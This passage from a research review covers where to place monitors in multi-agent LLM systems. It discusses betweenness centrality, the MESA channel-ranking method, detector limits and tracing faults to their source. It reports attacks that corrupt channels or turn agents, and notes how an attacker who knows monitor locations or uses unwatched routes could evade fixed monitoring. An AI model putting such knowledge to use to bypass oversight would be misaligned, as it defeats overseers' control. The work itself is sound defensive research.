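Epidemiologists have a different reason to watch hubs. Diseases tend to reach well-connected people early. Epidemiologists rarely have a map of who meets whom, but they can find well-connected people indirectly. If half of a population has two friends each and the other half has ten, the average is six. But people with ten friends appear on five times as many lists of friends as people with two, so the person at the end of a randomly chosen friendship has 8.7 friends on average. In general, that person has an average of μ + σ²/μ friends, where μ is the population's mean number of friends and σ² the variance. Researchers call this the friendship paradox.

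In *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, Christakis and Fowler (2010) tracked influenza at Harvard College in the autumn of 2009 by following 319 randomly chosen students and 425 others whom those students had named as friends. Based on diagnoses by medical staff, the epidemic occurred 13.9 days earlier among the friends than among the randomly chosen students. The difference was statistically significant by day 16, which was 46 days before new cases peaked.

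The friends' lead was only 3.2 days when measured by students' own reports of symptoms, so its size depends heavily on how one counts cases. Medical staff diagnosed 8% of the sample, or about 60 students. Students with the highest betweenness also fell ill about 16.5 days before those with the lowest, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 28 days. Students whose friends did not know each other were diagnosed about 32 days before those whose friends all did, the largest difference in diagnosis timing, because friends from separate groups give the disease independent ways to reach a student.

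An overseer who has the whole graph can pick the best-connected agents directly, without relying on the friendship paradox. *Efficient detection of contagious outbreaks in massive metropolitan encounter networks* (2014) used a week of travel records to simulate an epidemic among about three million bus passengers in Singapore. Monitoring people whom randomly chosen passengers had met on buses gave early warning. But Lee and Jo (2026), in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, note that monitoring the 0.01% of passengers with the most contacts gave earlier and more consistent warning.

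The same review supports placing monitors that block harm at hubs, because these monitors act rather like vaccinations. In one simulated epidemic, 437 people were infected at the peak without vaccination. Vaccinating ten random people a day lowered the peak to 174, vaccinating random friends of random people lowered it to 62, and vaccinating the best-connected people lowered it to 16. In another simulation, choosing people by degree or betweenness worked best when the map of the network was nearly complete, but choosing random people's friends worked better once more than half of the people were missing from the map. An overseer whose agents often contact outside agents may have a similarly incomplete map.

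Lee and Jo also cite work in which the best nodes for observing a network's overall state tended not to be hubs. Detecting a problem early calls for different sensors than getting a representative picture of the network.

The argument for early warning is weaker for AI agents. Influenza could enter the college almost anywhere, and well-connected people are, on average, fewer steps from wherever it starts. In the six-agent network, outside content enters only at Intake and Retrieval. Both have a betweenness of zero, but monitors on their outgoing channels read the content before Planner does. Planner is a better place to watch for early signs only if the overseer has no idea where the harm will begin.

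### What the scores leave out

Centrality scores each place separately, so it ignores overlap between monitors. In the six-agent network, every connected pair of agents has exactly one shortest path, so a channel's betweenness is the number of these paths that use it.

| Channel | Shortest paths through it | Routes it lies on |
|---|---|---|
| Coder → Reviewer | 5 | 2, 4, 5 |
| Intake → Planner | 4 | 1, 2 |
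| Planner → Coder | 4 | 2, 4 |
| Planner → Release | 3 | 1, 3 |
| Retrieval → Planner | 2 | 3, 4 |
| Retrieval → Coder | 2 | 5 |
| Reviewer → Release | 2 | 2, 4, 5 |

If the overseer places two monitors by score, one goes on Coder to Reviewer and the other on one of the two channels tied for second. If the second monitor goes on Intake to Planner, the pair covers four of the five routes. If it goes on Planner to Coder, the pair covers three, because the monitor on Coder to Reviewer already covers both routes through Planner to Coder. Planner to Release would complete the coverage, but it ranks fourth.

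The link from Reviewer to Release lies on as many routes as the link from Coder to Reviewer, but it ties for the lowest score. This is because the score counts only shortest paths, and the shortest paths to Release from Intake, Retrieval and Planner skip Reviewer. Harmful content can just as well take a longer path through Reviewer, inside a change to the code.

Choosing agents works better here. Planner has the highest betweenness and lies on four of the five routes. Coder has the second highest and lies on the fifth, so monitors on these two agents cover all five. But they may use far more of the budget than two monitors on channels. A monitor on a star's hub may also use far more, since the hub counts as one place even though every message in the network passes through it.

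The scores also don't account for the content of messages or how often agents send them. A channel that carries deployment instructions can have the same score as one that carries status reports. *Friendship Paradox Redux* (2013), a study of Twitter, concluded that network structure alone is not enough to predict how things spread between people, since users also differ in how active they are and how they divide their attention. The Friedkin-Johnsen model represents attention with the weights wᵢⱼ, which the overseer's graph does not contain.

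Finally, some agents are much easier to corrupt than others. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over the hub of a star and a 20% chance of taking over a leaf that reads web pages. At the average success rates that Abedini and colleagues measured, the leaf is nearly four times as risky as the hub (20% × 0.24, compared with 2% × 0.65). The underlying model matters too. In one set of their tests without a defence, the adversary turned 49% of agents running Ministral-3-14B and 9% of those running GPT-OSS-120B, a difference about as large as the one between hub and leaf. A monitor on the hub of a star would still read whatever the corrupted leaf sends to the others, but in the six-agent network, Retrieval can mislead Coder without Planner seeing the message.

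### When centrality is a usable first guess

Centrality is most useful when the network is close to a star, the overseer has only one or two monitors to place on agents, and there is no record of past attacks. The hub is then a good first choice, whether the harm begins there or at a leaf. If agents have many direct channels to each other, their centrality scores will be similar and a monitor on any one of them will be easy to bypass, so the ranking is little help in choosing which to monitor.

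Two changes make betweenness much more reliable for channels. The overseer can count only the shortest paths from where harm enters to where it takes effect, and recount after each pick without the channels that already have monitors. In the six-agent network, the first count includes only the shortest paths from Intake and Retrieval to Release. Both use the Planner-to-Release channel, so the first monitor goes there. Without that channel, the shortest paths from both agents run through the Coder-to-Reviewer and Reviewer-to-Release channels. A second monitor on either channel completes coverage of all five routes.

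This procedure needs only the graph and is still fast when there are too many routes to list. If the overseer can list the routes, the greedy algorithm measures coverage directly, so there is little reason to use centrality instead. Records of test attacks are better still, since they show which channels carried the harm.

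## Which channels carry the most damage in tested agent systems?

Recording test attacks on every channel takes many runs, and the records go out of date when the system changes. In *MESA*, Li and colleagues tested whether an overseer could do without these records. Their method uses only the graph and some ordinary tasks to rank channels by how much damage harmful content would do there. They then corrupted every channel in turn to check the ranking.

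### One corrupted channel at a time

Li and colleagues first ran the system normally on each task, then ran it again while a language model rewrote the messages on one channel to be wrong but still relevant. The agents downstream worked as usual and could ignore the false content, pass it on or build on it. An attack counted as successful if the system solved the task in the normal run but failed in the second.

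The tests covered three kinds of task and eight network shapes, with five to seven agents in each network: a chain, a ring, a hub (called a star in the previous section), a hierarchy, a hybrid, a mesh in which every agent writes to every other, and two random networks.

| Task | Test set | What the agents know |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 20 requests for refunds, exchanges and repairs | Each of five roles sees only its own records |
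| Software | 50 short Python problems | Five roles all see the same specification |
| Debate | 75 questions on mathematics and common sense | Identical agents all see the same question |

The agents ran on five open-weight models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so they were far weaker than today's leading models.

In customer service, the average attack success rate for one corrupted channel was about 35% in the chain and 10% in the mesh. The damage was also uneven within each network. The worst 20% of channels accounted for 59% of the successful attacks. That figure probably overstates the concentration, because the samples were small and some channels ranked among the worst by chance. When there was no attack, one model solved only 8 of the 20 customer-service tasks in the hierarchy, so an attack there had only eight chances to succeed.

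### Predicting the damage without attacks

MESA scores each channel on eight features. Six come from the graph. Three of these count towards risk:

- betweenness;
- a bottleneck score, which is 1 if the sender has no other path to the receiver and 1 − 1/L if the shortest detour has L steps;
- a bridge indicator, which is 1 if there is no detour and 0 if there is one.

Higher values of the other three factors indicate lower risk: the larger of the degrees of the two agents the channel joins, the sender's out-degree, and the receiver's in-degree. Li and colleagues reason that well-connected agents have more chances to compare messages and catch a false one. Monitoring hubs still makes sense because a corrupted hub misleads every agent it writes to, whereas a single false message to an uncorrupted hub is only one of many that the hub reads.

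The last two features come from probes, which are altered runs on clean tasks. One probe removes the channel, and the other keeps it but replaces its messages with filler that suits the sender's role and contains no information. Each probe measures how far the system's accuracy falls. With ten clean tasks and seven channels, the two probes take 140 altered runs as well as the ten normal ones.

To combine features with different units, MESA replaces each value with a rank r between 0 (the lowest value among the channels) and 1 (the highest). Tied channels share their average rank, and the bridge indicator stays at 0 or 1. For a feature that counts against risk, MESA uses 1 − r instead. The score is the plain average:

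MESA(e) = (1/8) Σ r̃_f(e),

where r̃_f(e) is the rank of channel e on feature f after this reversal. Here are the six graph features for the six-agent network from the earlier sections, with every column arranged so that a higher number means more risk.

| Channel | Betweenness | Bottleneck | Bridge | Endpoint degree | Out-degree | In-degree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder → Reviewer | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
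| Reviewer → Release | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Intake → Planner | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Planner → Coder | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Retrieval → Planner | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Retrieval → Coder | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Planner → Release | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

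Planner to Release ties for last place because messages can also go through Coder and Reviewer. That route carries the code, but not the instructions on when and where to deploy it. The probes would reveal this gap, since blanking those instructions would spoil most tasks, but probe results make up only a quarter of the score. Even if Planner to Release ranked first on both probes, it would score 0.45 and could rise no higher than fourth.

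Like any list of highest scores, MESA also ignores overlap: the top two channels in the table lie on the same three routes.

Li and colleagues began with eleven features and dropped three. The first measured whether the receiver could find a message's information elsewhere, but it mostly reflected how many other messages the receiver had. The second measured how much blanking a message changes the receiver's next reply, and it added only 0.3 percentage points to coverage at a 20% budget. The third measured how close the receiver is to a final decision, and it lowered coverage by 4.4 points. By comparison, the removal probe raised the coverage of the graph features by 14.3 points, and the blanking probe raised it by 19.4.

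Learning the weights from attacks on other network shapes did not help. On a measure that averages coverage over all budgets, equal weights scored 0.650 and learned weights 0.630. With learned weights, the two probes alone scored 0.641 and the graph features alone 0.473, so adding the graph features to the probes did not improve coverage. An overseer who can do only a few test runs could reasonably start with blanking alone.

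### How much of the damage the ranking finds

The main test used customer service, the three smallest models, and the five named shapes other than the mesh. Li and colleagues computed the probe results on half of the tasks and checked the ranking against attacks on the other half, then swapped the halves. Coverage here is the share of successful attacks whose false content entered through a watched channel.

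| Ranking | Coverage at a 10% budget | Coverage at a 20% budget |
|---|---|---|
| MESA | 33.9% | 42.9% |
| Graph features only | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| Random | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A ranking made in hindsight from the attack results covered 39.6% at the smaller budget. MESA therefore achieved about three-quarters of the possible improvement over random choice.

Budgets round up to whole channels, so a 10% budget allowed two channels in the hybrid network and one in each of the others. That averages 16% of the channels, which is why a random choice covered more than 10% of the attacks.

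Choosing channels by graph features alone was barely better than choosing them at random, which matters most for an overseer with a new system. Adding the probes, run on only about ten ordinary tasks, doubled the coverage at a 10% budget.

The ranking also held when several channels were corrupt at once. Across all eight network shapes and five models, attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the two top-ranked channels were corrupt, compared with 35% for two random channels and 26% for the two lowest-ranked. With five corrupt channels the advantage disappeared, partly because two of the networks have no more than five channels.

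### The detector sets the ceiling

Li and colleagues put a real detector on the chosen channels to find out how many attacks a monitor would stop. The detector compares each message with the evidence the receiver has from other sources, using natural language inference, which judges whether one text supports or contradicts another. If the detector flags a message, the system replaces it with a neutral placeholder and continues the run.

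| Placement | Attacks prevented | Accuracy on clean tasks | Detector calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MESA, 20% of channels | 32.2% | 93.3% | 3,105 |
| MESA, 40% | 33.1% | 92.0% | 6,008 |
| Random, 20% | 14.0% | 97.4% | 2,925 |
| Random, 40% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 5,944 |
| All channels | 34.0% | 90.9% | 13,990 |

Two-thirds of the attacks succeeded even when the detector read every channel, so placement can't be the reason they got through. MESA's placement on a fifth of the channels prevented 95% as many attacks as monitoring all of them. A perfect ranking could therefore have raised the share of attacks prevented by only about two percentage points, and any larger improvement has to come from a better detector.

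This detector is likely to be weakest on the channels that carry the most damage. It looks for contradictions with the receiver's other evidence, and there may be none if a fact reaches the receiver through only one channel. Small changes in individual agents are also difficult to detect. In a six-agent pilot in *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an attack through one agent's tools changed no single agent's state by more than 3% but changed the state of the whole system by 52%.

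The table also shows that accuracy on clean tasks was four points lower under MESA than under random placement, even though the detector flagged about 14% of harmless messages under both. This is probably because MESA picks channels whose messages the system can't do without, and the response to an alarm is to blank the message. False alarms therefore do the most harm on the channels most worth monitoring. One remedy is a milder response, as in SAIGuard, where the sender writes again any message that appears to have been altered in transit.

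Prevention was higher than coverage would suggest. If the detector stopped 34% of the attacks that entered on watched channels, and no others, 42.9% coverage would prevent about 15% of attacks, but the actual figure was 32.2%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of models. A monitor can also catch false content that entered elsewhere and reached its channel later, which coverage by point of entry doesn't count. This favours placing monitors on channels where content from several sources comes together.

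These results come from only ten combinations of model and network shape. The 95% intervals are 21% to 44% for MESA, 0% to 29% for random placement at the same budget, and 16% to 54% for watching everything. MESA probably beats random placement, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### When redundancy protects the system

In the software tasks, MESA covered only 1.2 percentage points more of the successful attacks than a random choice did, at both the 10% and 20% budgets. All the agents had the original specification, so they could check a false message against it. In the debates, where every agent saw the question, the attack success rate reached only about 7%. In customer service, by contrast, the supervisor may depend on one message from the database agent to learn when the customer bought the product.

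Extra paths have a similar effect. In the two random networks, which had no bridges, the correlation between MESA's scores and the actual damage averaged only 0.19, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For four of the five models, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero.

Redundancy of this kind is itself a defence. Giving the supervisor direct access to the purchase records may help more than putting a monitor on the database agent's channel. But it also gives one more agent access to customers' data, and it works only if the two copies are independent. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of how errors spread among agents, lists three built-in weaknesses of these systems: the growth of small errors, sensitivity to hubs, and "consensus inertia". Once several agents have settled on a false answer, their agreement no longer provides a check.

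The damage also depends on whether one channel or a whole agent is corrupt. In the experiments by Abedini and colleagues, the adversary often succeeded even in a fully connected network, because it could repeat the same false claim to every other agent for ten rounds. Li and colleagues corrupted a single channel in the mesh, so the receiver still got messages from all the other agents.

Dense networks are also harder to protect with a few monitors. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, points out that filtering one message is not enough if another route can produce the same effect. A single monitor therefore prevents less damage in a mesh, although a single false message does less damage there.

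### Damage and reach

MESA's scores leave out exposure, meaning how easily an attacker could get content onto a channel. To study it, Li and colleagues sorted the customer-service channels into four groups by what an attacker would need. Any customer can influence messages from the agent that talks to customers. An attacker needs access to records that users control to influence the database agent's messages, and access to curated documents to influence the policy agent's. To influence messages between internal agents, the attacker would have to compromise an agent or the connection itself.

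The most damaging channels were often the hardest to reach. In the ring, corrupting an internal channel succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with 5% to 18% for channels from the customer-facing and database agents. The database agent's messages did more damage than the customer-facing agent's, apparently because other agents treated database reports as facts and were more sceptical of what customers said.

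Attacks succeeded 70% of the time through the internal channel and 18% through the database channel, so the internal channel is the greater risk only if harmful content reaches it at least a quarter as often as it reaches the database channel. When the attacker could use only reachable channels, protecting the channel MESA ranked highest cut the attack success rate from 16.3% to 10.4% in the hub and from 5% to 3% in the chain. It did not change the rate in the hybrid, the ring or the mesh.

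Limiting the ranking to channels an attacker can reach makes sense only for attacks from outside, since honest errors and wrong goals can begin in any agent. The set of reachable channels can also change once an attacker learns where the monitors are. Li and colleagues found that monitoring a fixed set of top-ranked channels gave little protection against such an attacker in sparse networks.

MESA's original scores also correlated with the damage in a version of the customer-service system rebuilt in LangGraph, a widely used framework for agent workflows. The correlation was 0.71 for one model and 0.86 for the other, excluding the mesh, where almost no attack succeeded. Both versions had the same roles, tasks and network shapes, so this shows that the ranking does not depend on the software that runs the agents. It does not show that a ranking for one workflow suits another. The overseer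 should repeat the probes after changing a model, a role or a channel. The method does not suit systems that create new agents and channels for each task.

### Other tests of selective defence

Tests that place monitors on agents show similar results for where selection helps. *MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited the top 30% of agents by the sum of their degree, betweenness and closeness (how few steps separate an agent from the others). One of the six working agents was malicious. The table gives the system's percentage accuracy on common-sense questions.

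| Network | No attack | No defence | Random agents audited | Most central audited | All audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 91.8 | 68.7 | 85.7 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| Tree | 90.7 | 65.3 | 86.4 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
| Chain | 91.5 | 67.9 | 87.7 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| Ring | 88.9 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.4 |
| Fully connected | 90.9 | 68.8 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.4 |

Choosing agents by centrality gained three to five points over random choice in the star, tree and chain, but almost nothing in the other two networks, where every agent is equally central. Centrality did better here than MESA's graph features, which fits the earlier finding that centrality is a better guide to agents than to channels. The auditors were also much better than MESA's detector. When they found an error, they traced it back through earlier agents. Small models screened each answer first, and a panel of larger models voted on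 any answer that a small model flagged. On clean tasks, the panel cut false alarms from 11–13% to 2–3%.

Wang and colleagues tested BRA-Audit with audits at 40% of the candidate points, placed either greedily or at random. Compared with random placement, greedy placement raised accuracy on reasoning problems from 82% to 86% and the score for research ideas from 0.82 to 0.90. These gains are smaller than MESA's, probably because each auditor reads everything since the last audit point on its branch, so even a badly placed audit covers a lot. BRA-Audit prioritizes agents that have gone many rounds without an audit and outputs that much later work depends on. On a set of coordination tasks, ignoring the time since the last audit lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.76, and ignoring the amount of later work lowered it to 0.79. In systems that run for many rounds, rotating the monitors may therefore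 matter as much as finding the most influential places for them.

In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied accidental errors by introducing faults into more than 100 workflows. They changed an agent's instructions, removed some of its context or replaced its output, and matched the mix of faults to the failures that earlier research had found in real systems. Faults in the last agent did the most damage, followed by faults in the first, and agents with many inputs were more vulnerable than those with few. These results seem at first to contradict MESA, which counts a receiver's many inputs as a sign of lower risk.

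Both can be right because the faults are in different places. An agent with five inputs can compare a false message with the other four. If the same agent makes a mistake when it combines its inputs, every later agent receives the mistake and may have nothing to compare it with. The overseer should therefore worry less about each channel into such an agent and more about its output. In the six-agent network, that means watching the outputs of Planner and Coder, which each have two inputs.

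Ro and colleagues proposed a rule based on their findings: check the last agent, then the first, then the others in order of their number of inputs. At equal budgets, this gave higher accuracy than random or evenly spaced checks. But their tasks ended in an answer that the system could still correct, whereas a check on the output of Release would come after the deployment.

Fixed placement may also be the wrong goal if harmful content moves between channels. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a system called ARGUS on 108 tasks. ARGUS starts with the channels of highest betweenness, then chooses again after each round, giving most weight to channels whose messages resemble the suspected false claim. Without this second step, ARGUS lost between 63% and 76% of its effect on how far false claims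 shaped the final answer.

That result is hard to interpret, because ARGUS watched every channel except one. Changing which channel goes unwatched from round to round should not make so much difference, unless the gap happened to fall on a crucial channel or switching off the step also disabled something else. A test with two or three monitors would be more informative.

In *PropGuard*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the agents' responses to decide where to look closely, rather than choosing places in advance. A lightweight model scores every response, and a more compute-intensive one then examines the messages, memory and tool results around the most suspicious ones. On common-sense questions, this method cut the attack success rate from 52% to 16% when agents were connected in a chain and from 50% to 18% when they were connected in a tree. The second model reads only part of each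 run, but the overseer still has to collect records from every agent and run the first model on every response.

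## What must be watched to trace a fault to its source?

An alarm on Reviewer to Release lets the overseer stop the deployment, but the fault behind the alarm could have begun in any of five agents. One alarm is enough to detect a fault, but to locate it the overseer needs a set of alarms that would have been different if the fault had begun anywhere else.

### One pattern of alarms for each source

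Computer scientists call this the test cover problem. Crowston, Gutin and colleagues (2012), in *Parameterized Study of the Test Cover Problem*, define it for a list of items and a list of tests, where each test is positive for some items. A test separates two items if it is positive for exactly one of them. A test cover is a set of tests that separates every pair of items. The problem is to find the smallest test cover, and it is NP-hard. For an overseer, the tests are monitors, and the items are the possible sources of a fault, plus the case of no fault.

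In the six-agent network, assume that monitors never make mistakes, that only one agent is at fault, and that its fault spreads along every outgoing channel and through every later agent. Five monitors then give these patterns:

| Source of the fault | Intake → Planner | Retrieval → Planner | Planner → Coder | Coder → Reviewer | Reviewer → Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | alarm | – | alarm | alarm | alarm |
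| Retrieval | – | alarm | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Planner | – | – | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Coder | – | – | – | alarm | alarm |
| Reviewer | – | – | – | – | alarm |
| No fault | – | – | – | – | – |

The last column shows that one monitor is enough to detect a fault in any of the five agents before Release. Telling the sources apart takes all five monitors. Without the one on Coder to Reviewer, for example, faults in Coder and Reviewer would look the same. A monitor on Retrieval to Coder could replace the one on Retrieval to Planner, and a monitor on Planner to Release could replace the one on Planner to Coder, but no set of four channels is enough to distinguish all five sources. An overseer who already knows that a run failed, perhaps because a customer complained, can drop the monitor on Reviewer to Release, since the lack of an alarm from the other four then points to Reviewer.

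Six cases need at least three monitors, because k monitors can produce at most 2ᵏ patterns. Crowston and colleagues note that n cases never need more than n − 1, so six need at most five, provided that the available tests can separate them at all. The example needs all five because faults travel only downstream. In a chain of agents, moving the fault one agent further along removes its effects from exactly one channel, and only a monitor on that channel can separate the two agents.

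With fewer monitors, the overseer can sometimes trace a fault only to a group of agents. The six cases form 15 pairs. A monitor on Planner to Coder separates nine of those pairs, the most any single monitor can, because it splits the cases into two groups of three. The monitor on Reviewer to Release separates only five pairs. Together, the two monitors detect every fault and show whether it began in one of the first three agents or in one of the pair Coder and Reviewer.

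The overseer doesn't have to run all five monitors live. If the system keeps its messages, an alarm on Reviewer to Release can prompt someone to read the Planner to Coder messages, then continue upstream or downstream depending on the result. If every check were reliable, they would find the source in at most three checks.

### Finding burst pipes

Perelman, Abbas and colleagues (2015) compared detecting burst pipes with locating them in *Sensor placement for fault location identification in water networks*. A burst sends out a pressure wave, and a sensor raises an alarm if the wave is still strong enough when it arrives. In their smallest example, with ten pipes and eight possible sensor sites, two sensors detected every burst but produced only three alarm patterns, one of which fitted five pipes. With four sensors, each of the ten pipes had its own pattern. The agent network needs more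 monitors than that for only five sources. Pressure waves travel in all directions, so the sensors' ranges overlap in many ways, while the alarm patterns in a chain of agents differ by only one alarm at a time.

In a model of a real network with 1,156 pipes, 18 sensors were enough to detect 95% of bursts. It took 38 sensors to narrow every burst down to at most 20 pipes, and 79 to produce half as many patterns as there were pipes. A repair crew can search 20 pipes, and an overseer can examine two or three suspect agents by hand, so locating a fault exactly may not justify the extra monitors.

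The best sensors for detection also differ from the best sensors for location. A sensor that responds to every burst is ideal for detection but can't tell any of them apart, whereas one that responds to half of them distinguishes the most pairs. Perelman and colleagues nevertheless found little conflict in practice. The greedy algorithm made the same first seven choices for both goals. With 25 sensors, the placement for location detected almost as many bursts as the placement for detection and distinguished far more of them. An overseer who expects to need both can therefore plan for location from the start.

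### When the pattern misleads

The water study and the alarm table both assume perfect sensors. Real monitors make mistakes, and in the agent network a single mistake can lead to blaming the wrong agent. If Planner is at fault and the monitor on Planner to Coder misses it, the remaining alarms are the same as for a fault in Coder. If each of the five monitors is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right only 59% of the time. A monitor on Planner to Release adds nothing when the others are perfect, but when they can make mistakes, it provides a useful second reading of Planner's work.

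A fault may also spread through only some of an agent's outgoing channels. For example, Retrieval might send a sound document to Planner and a wrong one to Coder. With the five monitors in the table, the alarms would again match a fault in Coder. If this can happen with any agent, the overseer needs monitors on all seven. Two simultaneous faults can also be mistaken for one, because faults in Intake and Coder together set off the same alarms as a fault in Intake alone.

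BRA-Audit treats unwatched branches as suspect. When an auditor finds an agent's output safe, the system trusts that output for the rest of the round, and later auditors can stop reading there. If an auditor has cleared Planner's output but nobody has audited Retrieval's, an alarm on Coder's output leaves both Coder and Retrieval as suspects. Wang and colleagues also use the trusted outputs to limit how much work the system must redo.

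### Measurements instead of alarms

AgentSoV replaces yes-or-no alarms with noisy measurements that vary in size. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from Stream of Variation, a method that manufacturing engineers use to follow an error from one workstation through the rest of a production line. These engineers call a process observable if the measurements are enough to determine its internal state, and diagnosable if they are enough to distinguish sources of error.

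AgentSoV first groups the steps of a run into stages, such as retrieval, reasoning and the final answer. It describes stage k with a state equation and an observation equation:

xₖ = Fₖxₖ₋₁ + Bₖuₖ + Hₖzₖ + wₖ

yₖ = Cₖxₖ + vₖ.

The state xₖ is a short list of numbers describing the run at stage k, and Fₖ sets how much of it carries over from the stage before. The input uₖ is the information given to the stage, such as an instruction, and Bₖ describes its effect on the state. The disturbance zₖ is zero when the stage works normally, and Hₖ describes how a fault enters the state. In the second equation, yₖ is what a monitor measures from the stage's output, and Cₖ determines which parts of the state appear in that measurement. The terms wₖ and vₖ are random noise.

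Applying the state equation repeatedly gives the effect of a disturbance at stage k on the measurement at a later stage m. The effect is G(m, k)zₖ, where

G(m, k) = CₘFₘFₘ₋₁ … Fₖ₊₁Hₖ.

Read from right to left, the terms of G(m, k) describe how the disturbance enters the state, passes through each stage in turn, and appears in the output of stage m. Zhang and colleagues call G(m, k) the propagated signature of the disturbance. It has the same role as a row in the alarm table.

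In their illustration, the state has three parts, for retrieval, reasoning and verification. With their numbers, and a monitor that shows the whole state, two faults look like this:

| Fault | Measurement at stage 1 | Measurement at stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval fault of size 1 at stage 1 | (1, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.45, 0.32) |
| Reasoning fault of size 1 at stage 2 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

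If the overseer could see only the reasoning part at stage 2, a reading of 0.45 could come from a retrieval fault of size 1 or a reasoning fault of size 0.45. A measurement at stage 1 distinguishes the two.

To find the source of a failure, AgentSoV learns the normal behaviour of each stage from runs without faults, predicts every measurement, and subtracts the prediction from the actual value. It then chooses the disturbances that minimise

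‖e − Σₖ Gₖzₖ‖² + λ Σₖ ‖zₖ‖,

where e lists all the differences, Gₖ combines the signatures of a disturbance at stage k across the whole run, and λ sets the penalty for blaming more stages. Differences that are common in normal runs count for less in the first term. AgentSoV may therefore pass over a stage with a large difference if a disturbance at an earlier stage explains it.

The signatures also show which outputs are worth measuring. With a budget of b outputs, AgentSoV picks the set S that maximises

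log det(Σₘ Jₘ + ηI),

where the sum runs over the outputs in S. The matrix Jₘ records how much output m reveals about each possible disturbance compared with normal variation, I is the identity matrix, and η is a tiny number that keeps the determinant above zero.

This rule favours outputs that complement each other. Suppose two faults are possible. Outputs A and B each carry 9 units of information about the first fault and none about the second, while output C carries 4 units about the second and none about the first. With η = 0.01, the determinant for A and B is 18.01 × 0.01, or about 0.2. For A and C it is 9.01 × 4.01, or about 36. The rule therefore pairs A with C, even though B carries more information than C.

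### What AgentSoV found

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSoV on three sets of recorded runs. In Magentic-One, an orchestrating agent directs a web surfer, a coder and a terminal. Of its 94 runs, 54 contained a failure. In BFCL, a single agent calls tools, and 103 of the 164 runs had a fault. In AEGIS, five agents make ten calls in each run, with faults injected on purpose. The table gives the percentage of failures for which each method found the exact step or, for AEGIS, the exact set of faulty agents.

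| Runs | Random guess | GPT-5.5 reading the whole run | AgentSoV without propagation | AgentSoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 13.6 | 31.5 | 35.9 | 39.3 |
| BFCL | 11.7 | 16.5 | 27.6 | 37.5 |
| AEGIS | 9.0 | 16.5 | 46.7 | 46.8 |

AgentSoV did best on all three without using a language model, but it missed the exact step in about 60% of the Magentic-One failures. Its lead over GPT-5.5 there was about four runs. It named the right agent 61.9% of the time, compared with 46.1% for a random guess. When GPT-5.5 searched by repeatedly halving the run, as in the three-check search above, it found the exact step only 5.6% of the time. One wrong judgement early in such a search confines the rest of it to the wrong half.

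In the version without propagation, a disturbance affects only its own stage. Removing propagation lowered accuracy by 10 points on BFCL and 3 on Magentic-One, and made almost no difference on AEGIS. The placement rule relies on signatures at later stages, so the case for it is weaker where propagation adds little.

When Zhang and colleagues limited the number of outputs, AgentSoV did as well on Magentic-One with 10% of the stages as with all of them. BFCL needed wider coverage. One likely reason is that most of its measurements, such as the number of failed tool calls, describe only the current turn, so a fault in an unwatched turn has little effect on the measurements from other turns.

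The saving on Magentic-One is smaller than it sounds. Full observation finds the exact step only two times in five, so it is a weak baseline. The limit also applies only to outputs. The overseer would still have to record the instructions that go into every stage, because the model needs them to make its predictions.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues hid all the outputs of one agent at a time. On Magentic-One, accuracy fell most without the web surfer's outputs. On AEGIS, accuracy improved when either of two agents' outputs were hidden. A correct model could give an unhelpful output no weight, so this suggests that AgentSoV describes those two agents badly.

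One reason may be that its equations are linear, so a mistake twice as large has twice the effect. Agents often don't work like that. Reviewer, for example, either catches a missing security test or lets it through. People also have to define the stages by hand, and their choices limit what the method can trace. In one of the paper's examples, the first stage combines the orchestrator's plan with the web surfer's reply, so locating a fault in that stage doesn't show which of the two agents caused it. Zhang and colleagues leave both problems to future work. Their tests also cover only faults. An agent controlled by an adversary may behave quite differently from one that malfunctions, so the signature of a fault may point to the wrong place.

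### How often other methods find the source

Much of the research on tracing failures uses Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how errors spread through a run, then uses a language model to identify the correction that would have prevented the failure. This method found the exact step in 32.8% of the Magentic-One runs and 50% of the runs by automatically assembled teams. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DuoTrace, which gives a language model only the most unusual fifth of the steps and their neighbours. It found the exact step in 31% and 58.7% of the same two groups of runs, respectively. Newer models have since overtaken those used in these tests,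 so current figures may be higher.

Faults are hard to trace partly because records are incomplete. Who&When contains what the agents wrote, but not the full prompts, message histories and tool results they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, recorded both inputs and outputs for 220 failed runs. A language model given the correct answer to the task found the exact step at fault in 30% of cases when it had the full records, and in 17% when it had only the outputs. An overseer who wants to trace faults should record what each agent receives as well as what it sends. Some of this information never crosses a channel, so recording it requires monitors on the agents themselves.

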